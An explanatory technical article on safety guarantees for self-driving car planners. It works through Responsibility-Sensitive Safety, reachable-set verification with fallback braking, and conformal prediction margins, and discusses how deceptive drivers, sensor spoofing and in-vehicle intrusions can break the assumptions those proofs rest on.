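# Safety guarantees for autonomous vehicle planners under adversarial inputs

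## How a self-driving car plans, and what a safety guarantee says

A self-driving car's planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Some planners come with a safety guarantee, which is a proved statement that, if listed assumptions hold, the car will stay out of a defined set of bad states, either always or with a stated probability. The assumptions concern how other road users move, how accurately the car measures its surroundings, and how far its own motion can differ from the model used in the proof. An adversary is someone who manipulates the planner's inputs to make it fail, such as a driver who weaves on purpose, a person at the roadside with a laser, or an intruder in the car's software.

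### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which separate programs run in sequence. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction forecasts their movements, planning picks a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

For example, suppose the ego vehicle (the self-driving car whose planner is under discussion) is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a one-way street. A hatchback is 20 metres ahead in the left lane, travelling at 13 metres per second. It may stay there or move into the right-hand lane.

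Cameras record images of the hatchback, radar measures its speed, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points. Detection software reduces these data to a box labeled "car". In the open-source driving software Autoware, a tracker then gives the box an identity that persists from frame to frame and estimates its velocity, as Autoware's *Perception component design* explains. Next, the trajectory predictor, usually a neural network, forecasts the hatchback's future positions from its past ones. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a standard benchmark, the predictor must forecast eight seconds of motion from only one second of past motion, at ten positions a second, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Suppose the predictor outputs two paths for the hatchback, staying in its lane with probability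 0.9 and moving right with probability 0.1.

If the hatchback stays in its lane, the ego vehicle can hold its speed and pass. If it moves over, holding 15 metres per second would shrink the gap from 20 metres to 4 within the eight seconds, so the planner has to slow the ego vehicle down. The planner outputs a list of positions, speeds and accelerations, usually covering ten seconds with a point every tenth of a second, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*. The last program in the chain, documented in Autoware's *Control*, converts that list into a target steering angle, speed and acceleration.

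The planner receives information about the hatchback only through perception. Autoware's *Planning* lists what perception sends: objects with their predicted paths, obstacle points without shape or velocity, a grid that marks blind spots, and the state of the traffic lights. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) call this dependence a trust assumption, because each module relies on the one before it to be correct.

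Many newer systems train the stages together, because separately built modules fit together badly. A predictor can produce predictions that don't help the planner, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, and a detector can score well on a measure that has little to do with driving. The robotaxi company Waymo uses one large learned model, whose final part both predicts other road users' behavior and generates the car's own trajectory, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The stages are still there, though less distinct, and so is a separate check at the end. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic law, and Autoware keeps its validator running even when a learned planner replaces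 the rule-based one. Such checks are useful but don't prove that the car is safe, and Autoware's documentation expressly lists a guarantee of absolute safety among its non-goals.

### The parts of a guarantee

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out the logic. A proof establishes a property of a mathematical model. Assumptions tie the model to the real car on the real street. Hence:

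(the model has the property) and (the assumptions are true) ⇒ (the real car has the property)

A reader judging the value of a safety guarantee has to identify its bad event, assumptions, quantifier and horizon.

The bad event is usually a collision, but a guarantee need not cover every collision. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, argues for covering only collisions that the ego vehicle's own behaviour causes, because careful driving cannot stop a malicious driver from ramming the car. This is sensible, but it means that a guarantee about fault, such as those that safe-distance rules give, can hold even when another driver wrecks the car.

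A safety guarantee can depend on far narrower assumptions than its headline claim suggests. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves safety for a system that pairs machine learning with a simpler safety layer, but it explicitly assumes that all obstacles are static. The result also covers obstacles that move away from the ego vehicle, since these only lengthen the available stopping distance, so it is usable on a motorway with a central barrier. It does not cover the hatchback cutting in, and the paper leaves crossing and adversarial road users as an open problem.

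The quantifier separates two families. A worst-case guarantee holds for every behaviour in an assumed set, however unlikely, and for road users the proof typically works through reachable sets, meaning all the states a road user could be in at a given time. A probabilistic guarantee permits failure with a stated small probability, often by means of prediction regions, zones around the forecast path that contain the true path with that much confidence. Write B for the bad states, x(t) for the situation at time t, T for the horizon and W for the assumed set. The two statements are then:

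- Worst case: for every behaviour in W and every t up to T, x(t) is not in B.
- Probabilistic: the probability that x(t) is in B for some t up to T is at most ε.

A limit on collision risk applies over a particular horizon, or length of time, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a guarantee limits the risk to 1 per cent for each eight-second plan. An hour of driving contains 450 such plans. If each carried the full 1 per cent risk, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one collision in that hour would be about 99 per cent. Worst-case guarantees do not allow a small risk that accumulates over successive plans, though they too may hold only until the end of the current plan.

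Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers, published from 2014 to 2024, on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software acts on the physical world. More than half of the labels they assigned to these assumptions (53.8 per cent) concerned modelling, while 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception. They conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. One exception they cite assumes that at most k measurements go missing in any window of m, so a reader can see how much jamming the proof tolerates. They excluded security papers, so the survey doesn't show how researchers in that field state their assumptions. In other fields, the omission matters because an attacker can break an unstated assumption as easily as a stated one, and nobody will be monitoring it.

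Now suppose the proof is sound and the ego vehicle hits the hatchback all the same. Then at least one assumption was false on that street. An adversary cannot make a valid theorem false and can only make one of its assumptions false, so the useful thing to ask about any attack is which assumption it breaks. (The inference does not run backwards. A broken assumption removes the reason to expect safety, and the car may still get home by luck.)

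The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, in a comment under *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, objected that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He argued that the car would need a perfect measure of its own ignorance, and that no method can guarantee it will recognise everything new, from unfamiliar scooters to kangaroos. The post's author conceded the general claim but defended the narrower one about cars that do not cause accidents. Dietterich then suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far the assumptions shrink. That seems the right standard, and it suits the adversarial case because removing an assumption from a proof leaves an attacker one fewer to break.

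### Three ways in

An adversary can attack the planner just by driving. The hatchback's driver might drift towards the lane marking and back, so that the predictor forecasts a merge and the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily, or hold a steady line until the last moment and then cut across. The sensor measurements are accurate, the data reach the planner intact, and the driver cannot exceed what tyres and engine allow, so a guarantee that rests only on those physical limits still holds. But the attack breaks any assumption that this driver resembles the drivers in the predictor's data, and most probabilistic guarantees need some version of that assumption. Worst-case guarantees are also exposed where they assume good conduct as well as physical limits, for instance that nobody swerves into an occupied lane.

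Attacks on the sensors work differently, because they give the planner false information about the road. An attacker can fire laser pulses into a lidar to make it detect a car that does not exist, or put a pattern on a real car so that the camera software misses it. Real road users still stay within their assumed limits, and the planner still works as designed, but it computes a trajectory that is safe for the falsely detected scene rather than the real one. The measurement error exceeds the bound that the guarantee assumes, often without stating it.

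Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in *SoK*, their survey of sensor attacks, that fooling one component is not enough to turn a false reading into a dangerous manoeuvre. In their example, a ghost vehicle within 5 metres would trigger hard braking at once, but attackers have trouble producing one that close against modern lidars. A moving ghost vehicle at medium range is more feasible, provided it persists over many frames. The tracker gives it a velocity, the predictor extends its path into the ego lane, and the planner brakes hard for a conflict that exists only in the forecast. The chain of components amplifies the error in this case, but it can also absorb one, for example when the camera outweighs the lidar in the combined estimate.

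An attacker's remaining option is to alter data inside the car. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a threat model for Autoware in which a rogue program joins the network that carries messages between modules, or a compromised module sends correctly formatted messages with stale or inconsistent contents. The street is unchanged, and the physical sensors may be working perfectly. A guarantee then holds only to the extent that it relies on components the intruder can't reach. For example, if the intruder alters the hatchback's predicted path, Autoware's emergency braking can still use the obstacle points, which never pass through the predictor, but it has no accurate data left to use if those points are altered too.

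An intruder can also attack after the planner has finished. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes attacks that override the steering commands after the driving model produces them. The plan may then satisfy every condition of the theorem while the car does something else. The theorem also assumes that the car carries out the plan, and improving the planner cannot prevent these attacks from violating that assumption.

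### Adversary, disturbance and misspecification

In control theory, a disturbance is any influence on the vehicle's motion or surroundings that the model leaves unspecified, such as wind, a worn tyre or the slope of the road. The disturbance set contains all the disturbances that a guarantee is proved against. An adversary is a person who, unlike a disturbance, has an aim, and who may know the controller and choose each push to do the most harm. A disturbance set is misspecified when it does not contain what actually happens. Black ice can cause this without an adversary. An adversary can also do harm when the set is not misspecified.

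The word "adversary" is confusing because theorists often use an imaginary one as a mathematical device. In *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025), for example, a "malevolent adversary" perturbs the equations of motion, but it represents the designer's worry that those equations are wrong rather than a real attacker.

A small example shows how the three relate. Let x be the ego vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and let it be safe as long as x stays between −0.5 and 0.5. At each step the controller can move the car sideways by u, at most 0.2 metres either way, and a disturbance w moves it by at most 0.1:

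next x = x + u + w

The controller steers the car back towards the centre as far as it can. If the car is more than 0.2 metres off, the controller reduces the offset by 0.2 metres and the disturbance adds at most 0.1, so the offset shrinks. Otherwise, the controller cancels the offset, and the disturbance leaves the car at most 0.1 metres off. A car that starts inside the safe range therefore never leaves it.

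The argument holds whatever the source of w. It could be a crosswind, or false steering added by an intruder who has studied the controller and pushes the car by up to 0.1 metres at every step, always in the worst direction. If the car starts at the lane centre, this intruder can hold it at most 0.1 metres off centre. The worst-case guarantee therefore covers every adversary who stays inside the assumed set, without a separate security theorem. In *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) likewise treat an attacker who injects false data into the control signal as a disturbance of bounded size. They do so for a general class of linear systems, of which the lane example is a one-dimensional case.

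They also ask how large the disturbance set can grow before no controller can keep the system safe. In the lane example, the limit is 0.2 metres. An adversary who can push the car by 0.3 metres at every step gains at least 0.1 metres per step on any controller and forces the car out of its lane within a few steps. A guarantee proved for 0.1 metres would then be misspecified, and enlarging the set to 0.3 metres would not fix it, because no controller could meet the new guarantee.

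Probabilistic guarantees depend more on whether disturbances are deliberate. Suppose the model assumes that pushes of 0.3 metres, always to the left, occur independently with a probability of one in a thousand at each step. Starting from the lane centre, this controller fails to keep the car safe after four such pushes in a row. Under these assumptions, the probability of a push at each of four given steps is one in a trillion, but an adversary can deliver four deliberately. Each push is of a size the model allows, and only the assumed frequency is wrong. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) takes a middle course by letting a hostile environment choose the probability distribution at every step from an assumed set. This protects against some deliberate behaviour, but the set can also be misspecified.

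All of these calculations take x as known, as Trodden and colleagues do in their first assumption. If a false position reading puts the car 0.6 metres to the left of its true position, the same controller steers it right from the centre of the lane by 0.2 metres a step, and the car leaves the lane on the third step even with no disturbance.

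## Guarantees against every permitted behaviour of other road users

Any worst-case guarantee for driving must specify what other road users may do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, bases this specification on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), states five common-sense rules mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, insist on its right of way or drive carelessly where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

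### The safe following distance

The first RSS rule applies when the ego vehicle follows another car in a single lane. The ego vehicle needs enough room to stop if the front car suddenly brakes at b_front, the hardest braking the rule allows for. In the worst case, the ego vehicle accelerates at rate a throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at its minimum rate, b_ego.

During the response time the ego vehicle covers v_ego·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_ego + a·ρ. Braking from that speed takes a further (v_ego + a·ρ)² / (2·b_ego), while the front car stops within v_front² / (2·b_front). The safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if the difference is negative:

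gap = v_ego·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_ego + a·ρ)² / (2·b_ego) − v_front² / (2·b_front)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the front car starts braking at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

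Comparing stopping points is enough only if the cars cannot touch earlier, and Hasuo (2022) sets out the proof that they cannot in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. In the worst case, the ego vehicle accelerates as hard as it can throughout the response time, while the front car brakes as hard as it can from the start. Since the ego vehicle then brakes more gently than the front car, once it is the faster of the two it stays faster until it stops. The gap therefore cannot grow again after it starts to shrink, so it is smallest either at the start or when the ego vehicle stops. If the cars are apart at both moments, they never touch.

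Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole journey by induction. Whenever the gap falls to the safe minimum, the ego vehicle must brake as assumed. It then either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies from there.

The proof requires b_ego to be smaller than b_front. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision when the ego vehicle has the better brakes. For example, an ego vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² might follow a loaded lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², with both travelling at 20 m/s. The formula gives a gap of 1.25 metres because the ego vehicle stops much sooner. But the ego vehicle gains 3 metres on the lorry while reacting and another 4.5 before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of 7.5 metres. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for such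 cases.

### Blame and collision

If the front car in the first example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, the required gap rises to 61.5 metres, and the actual gap is 5 metres too short. The ego vehicle hits the front car at √(2 × 4 × 5), or about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The theorem is still true, because it assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In practice the ego vehicle might well avoid the collision, since it would only have to brake at 4.4 m/s² rather than 4, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

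RSS guarantees only that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision, not that it will never be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot avoid a collision if the cars around it close in, and that it could rule this out only by staying off the road.

The difference matters for the hatchback from the earlier example, which is travelling at 13 m/s, 20 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s. With the same limits as above, the safe gap is 41.6 metres. If the hatchback cuts in 20 metres ahead and brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle can hit it at about 13 m/s despite braking as the car-following rule requires. Under RSS, the hatchback is at fault for cutting in recklessly, provided the ego vehicle could not safely avoid the crash. Hasuo sees a benefit in such rules for manufacturers, who currently can't tell where their liability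 ends, though passengers might care more about avoiding the crash.

### Computing everything the others could do

RSS needs a separate rule, with its own proof, for each kind of traffic situation. Set-based prediction avoids this by computing each road user's reachable set, meaning everywhere it could be, whatever the situation. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff compute this set by starting from every position and speed consistent with the measurement error and applying every acceleration within an assumed limit. They then narrow it with traffic rules: vehicles do not reverse in their lane, they stop accelerating at a maximum speed, and they change lanes only into a lane with the same direction of travel.

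If the hatchback can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², the set after one second runs from 9 to 17 metres ahead of its present position. After two seconds it runs from 10.6 metres, where the hatchback would have stopped under full braking, to 42 metres. If the hatchback is also assumed to keep to a 60 km/h limit, the far end drops to 32.5 metres. The set also extends into the ego vehicle's lane, because the street is one-way and changing lanes is legal.

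The size of the set depends on when the software applies the rules. If it deletes illegal positions only after computing the set, some legal positions remain that a car could reach only by breaking a rule. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes a method that removes these too, which leaves more room for the ego vehicle without excluding any legal behaviour.

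The planner avoids these sets with the help of a fallback manoeuvre, a pre-computed action such as braking to a stop. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the cycle:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, usually based on what the others will most likely do.
2. The safety layer finds the last point on it from which the car could still escape every reachable set.
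3. It attaches a fallback manoeuvre at that point, ending in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place.
4. If the combined trajectory touches no reachable set, the car may drive it. Otherwise the car continues on the last trajectory that passed, including its fallback.

The proof is again by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle, it either has a newly checked trajectory or keeps the old one, whose fallback already allowed for everything other road users could legally do in the meantime.

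The hatchback example shows how the guarantee works and how it restricts overtaking. If the ego vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 27 metres. The hatchback, even braking as hard as the limit allows, stops at least 30.6 metres from the ego vehicle's current position. A fallback therefore exists, with 3.6 metres to spare. But the ego vehicle is closing at 2 m/s, so the margin is gone after 1.8 seconds. To overtake, the planner has to assume that the hatchback will not cut in at such short range.

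Pek and Althoff treat cutting off the ego vehicle as a traffic violation for which the other driver is responsible, so this guarantee is also about fault. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, a paper on the method, calls it "legal safety". *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) notes that when traffic law is used to narrow the set of behaviours a planner considers, the planner can guarantee that its vehicle won't be at fault in a collision, but not that it won't be hit.

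### Why a false forecast does not break the proof

The safety check does not use the learned trajectory predictor. Its reachable sets depend on the measured positions and speeds, the map and the assumed limits. A forecast affects only the proposed trajectory. An attacker who perturbs the forecast can therefore make the planner propose bad trajectories, and perhaps make the car brake repeatedly, but the car still drives only trajectories that have passed the check.

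Pek and Althoff tested this on a BMW with a malicious planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner drove the BMW at a foam dummy car without reacting to it, and the safety layer stopped the BMW in front of the dummy. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) reports that the car executed only safe trajectories even when the planner was unaware of other traffic. Neither test involved an attacker who searched for the worst possible plan, but the proof does not depend on how the plan was produced.

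Planners can still use forecasts under this arrangement. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that uses a probabilistic forecast and permits a small risk of collision in its plan, but applies the first step only if a fallback clear of the reachable sets still exists afterwards. *SanDRA* (2025), which has a large language model make the driving decisions, uses the most likely movement of the car in front only to rule out further options for the ego vehicle. A false forecast there could make the car drive too cautiously or leave it without a plan, but could not add an unsafe option.

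The protection disappears when a forecast makes the reachable set smaller. Suppose the planner drops the right-hand lane from the hatchback's set whenever the predicted chance of a merge is below 1 per cent. If an attacker pushes the forecast from 10 per cent to below 1, the proof no longer covers the merge, even though the danger is real. Designers have good reason to want smaller sets. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes a planner that avoids sets narrowed by direction of travel, and *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a method that learns reachable sets while driving. The guarantee in any such design depends partly on whether another driver, or an intruder, can influence the information used to narrow the sets.

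### What the proofs take for granted

RSS and set-based prediction both start from measured positions and speeds. If the front car in the first example is travelling at 18 m/s but the ego vehicle measures 20 m/s, the safe gap is 4.75 metres longer than the computed one. Koopman and colleagues object that filtering cannot eliminate the chance of a run of wildly wrong readings. One remedy is to add a margin, as set-based prediction does for errors of known size. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) proposes using two independent sensing systems, for example cameras alone and radar with lidar. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. This works well against mud on a lens but poorly against an attacker who falsifies both systems at the same moment, because the failures are then not independent.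 A margin does not help when the sensors miss an object altogether, and Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

The premise most open to challenge is that other road users stay within the assumed limits. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that some owners fit better brakes and tyres, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. Pek and Althoff's road tests assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which a running child easily exceeds. The best reply is that the limits can change. Pek and colleagues drop an assumption for any road user who breaks it, such as a pedestrian who steps out on a red light. This helps once the misbehaviour is visible, but much less against a driver who obeys every rule until he swerves. Pek and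 Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common sense, but their own proof assumes that others follow the law, so the two approaches differ less than they suggest.

Friction and slope determine whether the braking figures are achievable. The maximum braking force is the coefficient of friction times the force pressing the car onto the road. On a hill that pressing force is smaller, and gravity also pulls the car down the slope. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning. Weather data for the road as a whole is not enough, Koopman and colleagues explain, because the front car may brake on a cleared track while the ego vehicle's wheels, slightly to one side, are on ice. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small domains, each with its own limits and proof. At 25 m/s and a response time of half a second, the required gap is 40.5 metres when both cars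 have good grip, and 695.3 metres when only the ego vehicle is on ice. The car uses the short gap on dry roads and the long one where it expects ice. Each proof holds inside its domain, but the car chooses the right domain only with some probability, so the overall guarantee is no longer purely worst-case.

Even a short delay in responding can cause a collision. If the ego vehicle in the first example takes 1.5 seconds to respond instead of 1, the safe gap grows from 56.5 to 73.4 metres, and a car that kept only 56.5 metres would hit the front car at 11.6 m/s. A computer fault, or an intruder who overloads the processor, could cause such a delay. Set-based prediction has a good defence against this. Pek and colleagues keep the last checked fallback trajectory in a separate, redundant memory, so the car can follow it even if the computer produces nothing new. The fallback already allows for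 hard braking by the front car, so the ego vehicle does not have to notice the braking first. The ego vehicle still needs a working controller to follow the stored trajectory.

Finally, the ego vehicle has to brake as well as the proof assumes. Overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres and worn tread can all reduce its braking. If the ego vehicle in the first example brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4, it hits the front car at 11 m/s. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car could test its brakes occasionally, although they admit that this needs more work. The usual figures do leave some reserve. Hasuo defines the ego vehicle's braking rate as the hardest comfortable braking, and most cars can brake considerably harder than that on a dry road. On ice that reserve is gone, and the friction premise is also doubtful.

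### The price of wide limits

Widening every limit would protect these premises, but the ego vehicle would have to keep larger gaps. In the first example, assuming that the front car could stop instantly would cover any braking and raise the gap from 56.5 to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which does not allow normal traffic. Weast makes the same point with race cars, arguing that if the limit had to cover every vehicle in the world, the one with the best brakes would determine every following distance. Other drivers would presumably move into such gaps, and each time the ego vehicle would again be too close to the car ahead.

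Wide limits also make some manoeuvres impossible. Koopman and colleagues observe that assuming every parked car might hide a child who will run out at the worst moment leads to permanent gridlock. Reachable sets also grow with time until they cover the whole road. A short planning horizon keeps them small, but the fallback has to fit inside it, which requires harder braking. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise, since a gentler fallback takes longer and makes the car more cautious.

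Pek and Althoff ran their check on recordings of four drives by a human driver in ordinary traffic, on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64 per cent. They judged 47 of these failures to be justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. Of the 54 false alarms, 33 arose because the software did not yet include the right-of-way rules, so it predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the road. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds.

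This result is encouraging and better than the theoretical objections suggest, but it depends on the limits chosen. The experiments' listed settings capped other vehicles' acceleration and braking at 5 m/s², whereas Pek and colleagues had used 8 m/s² in earlier simulations. Drivers can brake harder than 5 m/s² in an emergency, and a cap that allowed for this would have produced larger sets and probably more interventions.

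More detailed traffic rules can recover some of the lost freedom. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a planner for streets where parked cars or buildings block the view, also uses traffic rules to limit its reachable sets, and acts on an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback exists for everything in those sets. Each added rule gives the car more room when people obey it, but is also another assumption an adversary can break. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* says that formalising human traffic rules is much harder than it looks, and that most work has not gone far beyond driving direction and safe distance.

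### Who sets the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, because these values determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. Weast expects the values to vary with local habits, so a distance considered safe in Germany may not be considered safe in Italy.

The technical standard available so far is IEEE 2846, which IEEE (2022), a professional body for engineers, published in April 2022. Its binding part is a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in common scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that these assumptions concern how road users move, and that they should make driving safer without restricting the car unnecessarily. A developer who follows the standard has to consider, for instance, how hard a car ahead might brake, but still has to find a value for it. Certad,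 Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method and took their values from recorded traffic. A companion document, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, gives guidance on choosing and validating such values.

The standard remains in force, and its scope is narrow. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's description, the standard excludes errors of prediction and perception, and compliance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. IEEE has approved an amendment, 2846a, which covers additional scenarios involving lane changes and more types of road user. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) reported that the approved draft was on sale and the formal version would follow in the summer.

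Eight companies have a vote in the working group: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attend occasionally as observers. The industry therefore decides which assumptions a developer must consider, and each developer decides how wide a range of behaviour each one covers.

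## Guarantees with a stated probability

Worst-case guarantees depend on limits that someone has to choose, and wide limits leave the ego vehicle little room to maneuver. A designer can instead measure how wrong the trajectory predictor usually is and keep a margin of that size. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past errors to calculate a margin that has a proven probability of being large enough. It does not assume that the errors follow any particular distribution.

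### From past errors to a margin

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Collect N recorded trajectories that played no part in training the predictor. These are the calibration trajectories.
2. Run the predictor on the beginning of each one and compare the forecast with what the road user then did. The score is the largest distance between predicted and actual position over the horizon.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the accepted probability of failure, and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score C.
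4. On the road, stay at least C away from every predicted position, in addition to the room the vehicles themselves take up.

With 99 calibration trajectories and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so C is the 90th smallest score. Suppose C is 1.5 metres for forecasts of the next two seconds, and the hatchback's predicted path stays in the left lane. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, each in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, pass with 1.7 metres between them. This gap is larger than C, so the ego vehicle can overtake. If C were 2 metres, it would have to stay behind the hatchback.

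The circles of radius C around the predicted positions form the prediction region, and its coverage is the probability that the true trajectory lies inside it. If k is larger than N, the number of calibration trajectories, there is no kth score and the method sets C to infinity. Higher coverage therefore requires more data. To keep C finite, a failure probability of 0.1 requires at least 9 calibration trajectories, and 0.001 requires at least 999.

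### Why the coverage holds

The proof requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this condition.

The hatchback's score, which is unknown until afterwards, and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in total. If all 100 are exchangeable and no two are equal, the hatchback's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If it is among the 90 smallest, at most 89 calibration scores are smaller, so it is no larger than C. The probability that it is no larger than C is therefore 90%, and ties can only raise that probability. Because the score is the largest error over the horizon, the hatchback then stays within C of the forecast at every predicted moment. For any N, the same argument gives a coverage of at least k/(N + 1), which is at least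 1 − α.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses the triangle inequality to turn coverage into a bound on the probability of collision. Suppose two vehicles touch when their centres are r apart. If the hatchback is within C of its predicted position and the ego vehicle is at least C + r from that position, the two are at least r apart. The probability of a collision at the predicted moments is therefore at most α, provided the planner can find a trajectory that keeps the ego vehicle that far away. The proof also assumes that the ego vehicle's movements do not change how the others behave.

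The guarantee covers only the predicted moments, not the time between them. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states this limit for its own method. With half-second steps, a car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres between checks.

Lindemann and colleagues tested their planner in the driving simulator CARLA, at an intersection with four pedestrians. They accepted a 5 per cent probability of failure. They trained the predictor on 1,000 trajectories, calibrated on 1,500 and ran the car on 100 more. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of those 100 runs.

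This is encouraging evidence for the method in practice, but the experiment did not test the exact procedure in the proof. Each run had 60 planning steps, while the margins were large enough to cover only 30, because the researchers had too few calibration trajectories for more. They also let the planner breach a margin, with a penalty, so that it always had a solution.

### Poor predictors

The proof does not require the predictor to be accurate. A predictor that always predicted that every vehicle would stand still would also reach 90 per cent coverage, but C would then be roughly the distance a fast car covers in two seconds, and the ego vehicle could hardly move in traffic.

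Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, measured this effect on 300 recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They calibrated how far the planner overestimated the ego vehicle's clearance from other road users. When the planner estimated clearance from a single forecast, they had to subtract 1.43 metres from the estimate and could certify 68.7 per cent of the test trajectories as free of collisions. When it averaged over the worst of many sampled forecasts, they had to subtract 0.03 metres and could certify 87.3 per cent. Coverage was above the 90 per cent target both times, so the guarantee was no more valid with the better estimate.

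### What counts as a new case

Exchangeability is hard to arrange because consecutive seconds of one drive resemble each other, so a thousand planning moments from ten drives are not a thousand independent cases. Chang and Ahmed's method treats each drive as one case and uses the worst score in that drive. The guarantee then holds jointly for all evaluated moments of a new drive, but N is the number of drives, which is much smaller than the number of moments.

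The new drive must also come from the same population as the calibration drives. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately with the single forecast, the correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. They warn against reading this as a ranking of cities, since a few large errors among 50 calibration drives produced the Singapore figure. Still, a car that used Pittsburgh's correction in Singapore would have no guarantee. The guarantee also would not apply if an attacker had altered the car's forecasts, unless the calibration data contained the same attack.

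### An average over situations

The 90 per cent is an average over all the situations in that population. Suppose nine situations in ten are on quiet straight roads, where the region always contains the true trajectory, and one in ten is at a busy junction, where it never does. Average coverage is 90 per cent, so the theorem holds, but the margin is too small every time the car crosses the junction. Similarly, if one driver in twenty cuts in without warning, the region could miss the true trajectory for all of them while average coverage still reaches 90 per cent.

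The probability is also an average over the sets of calibration trajectories that could have been collected. With N = 99 and α = 0.1, the true coverage of a margin varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With an unlucky calibration set, it could easily be 86 per cent.

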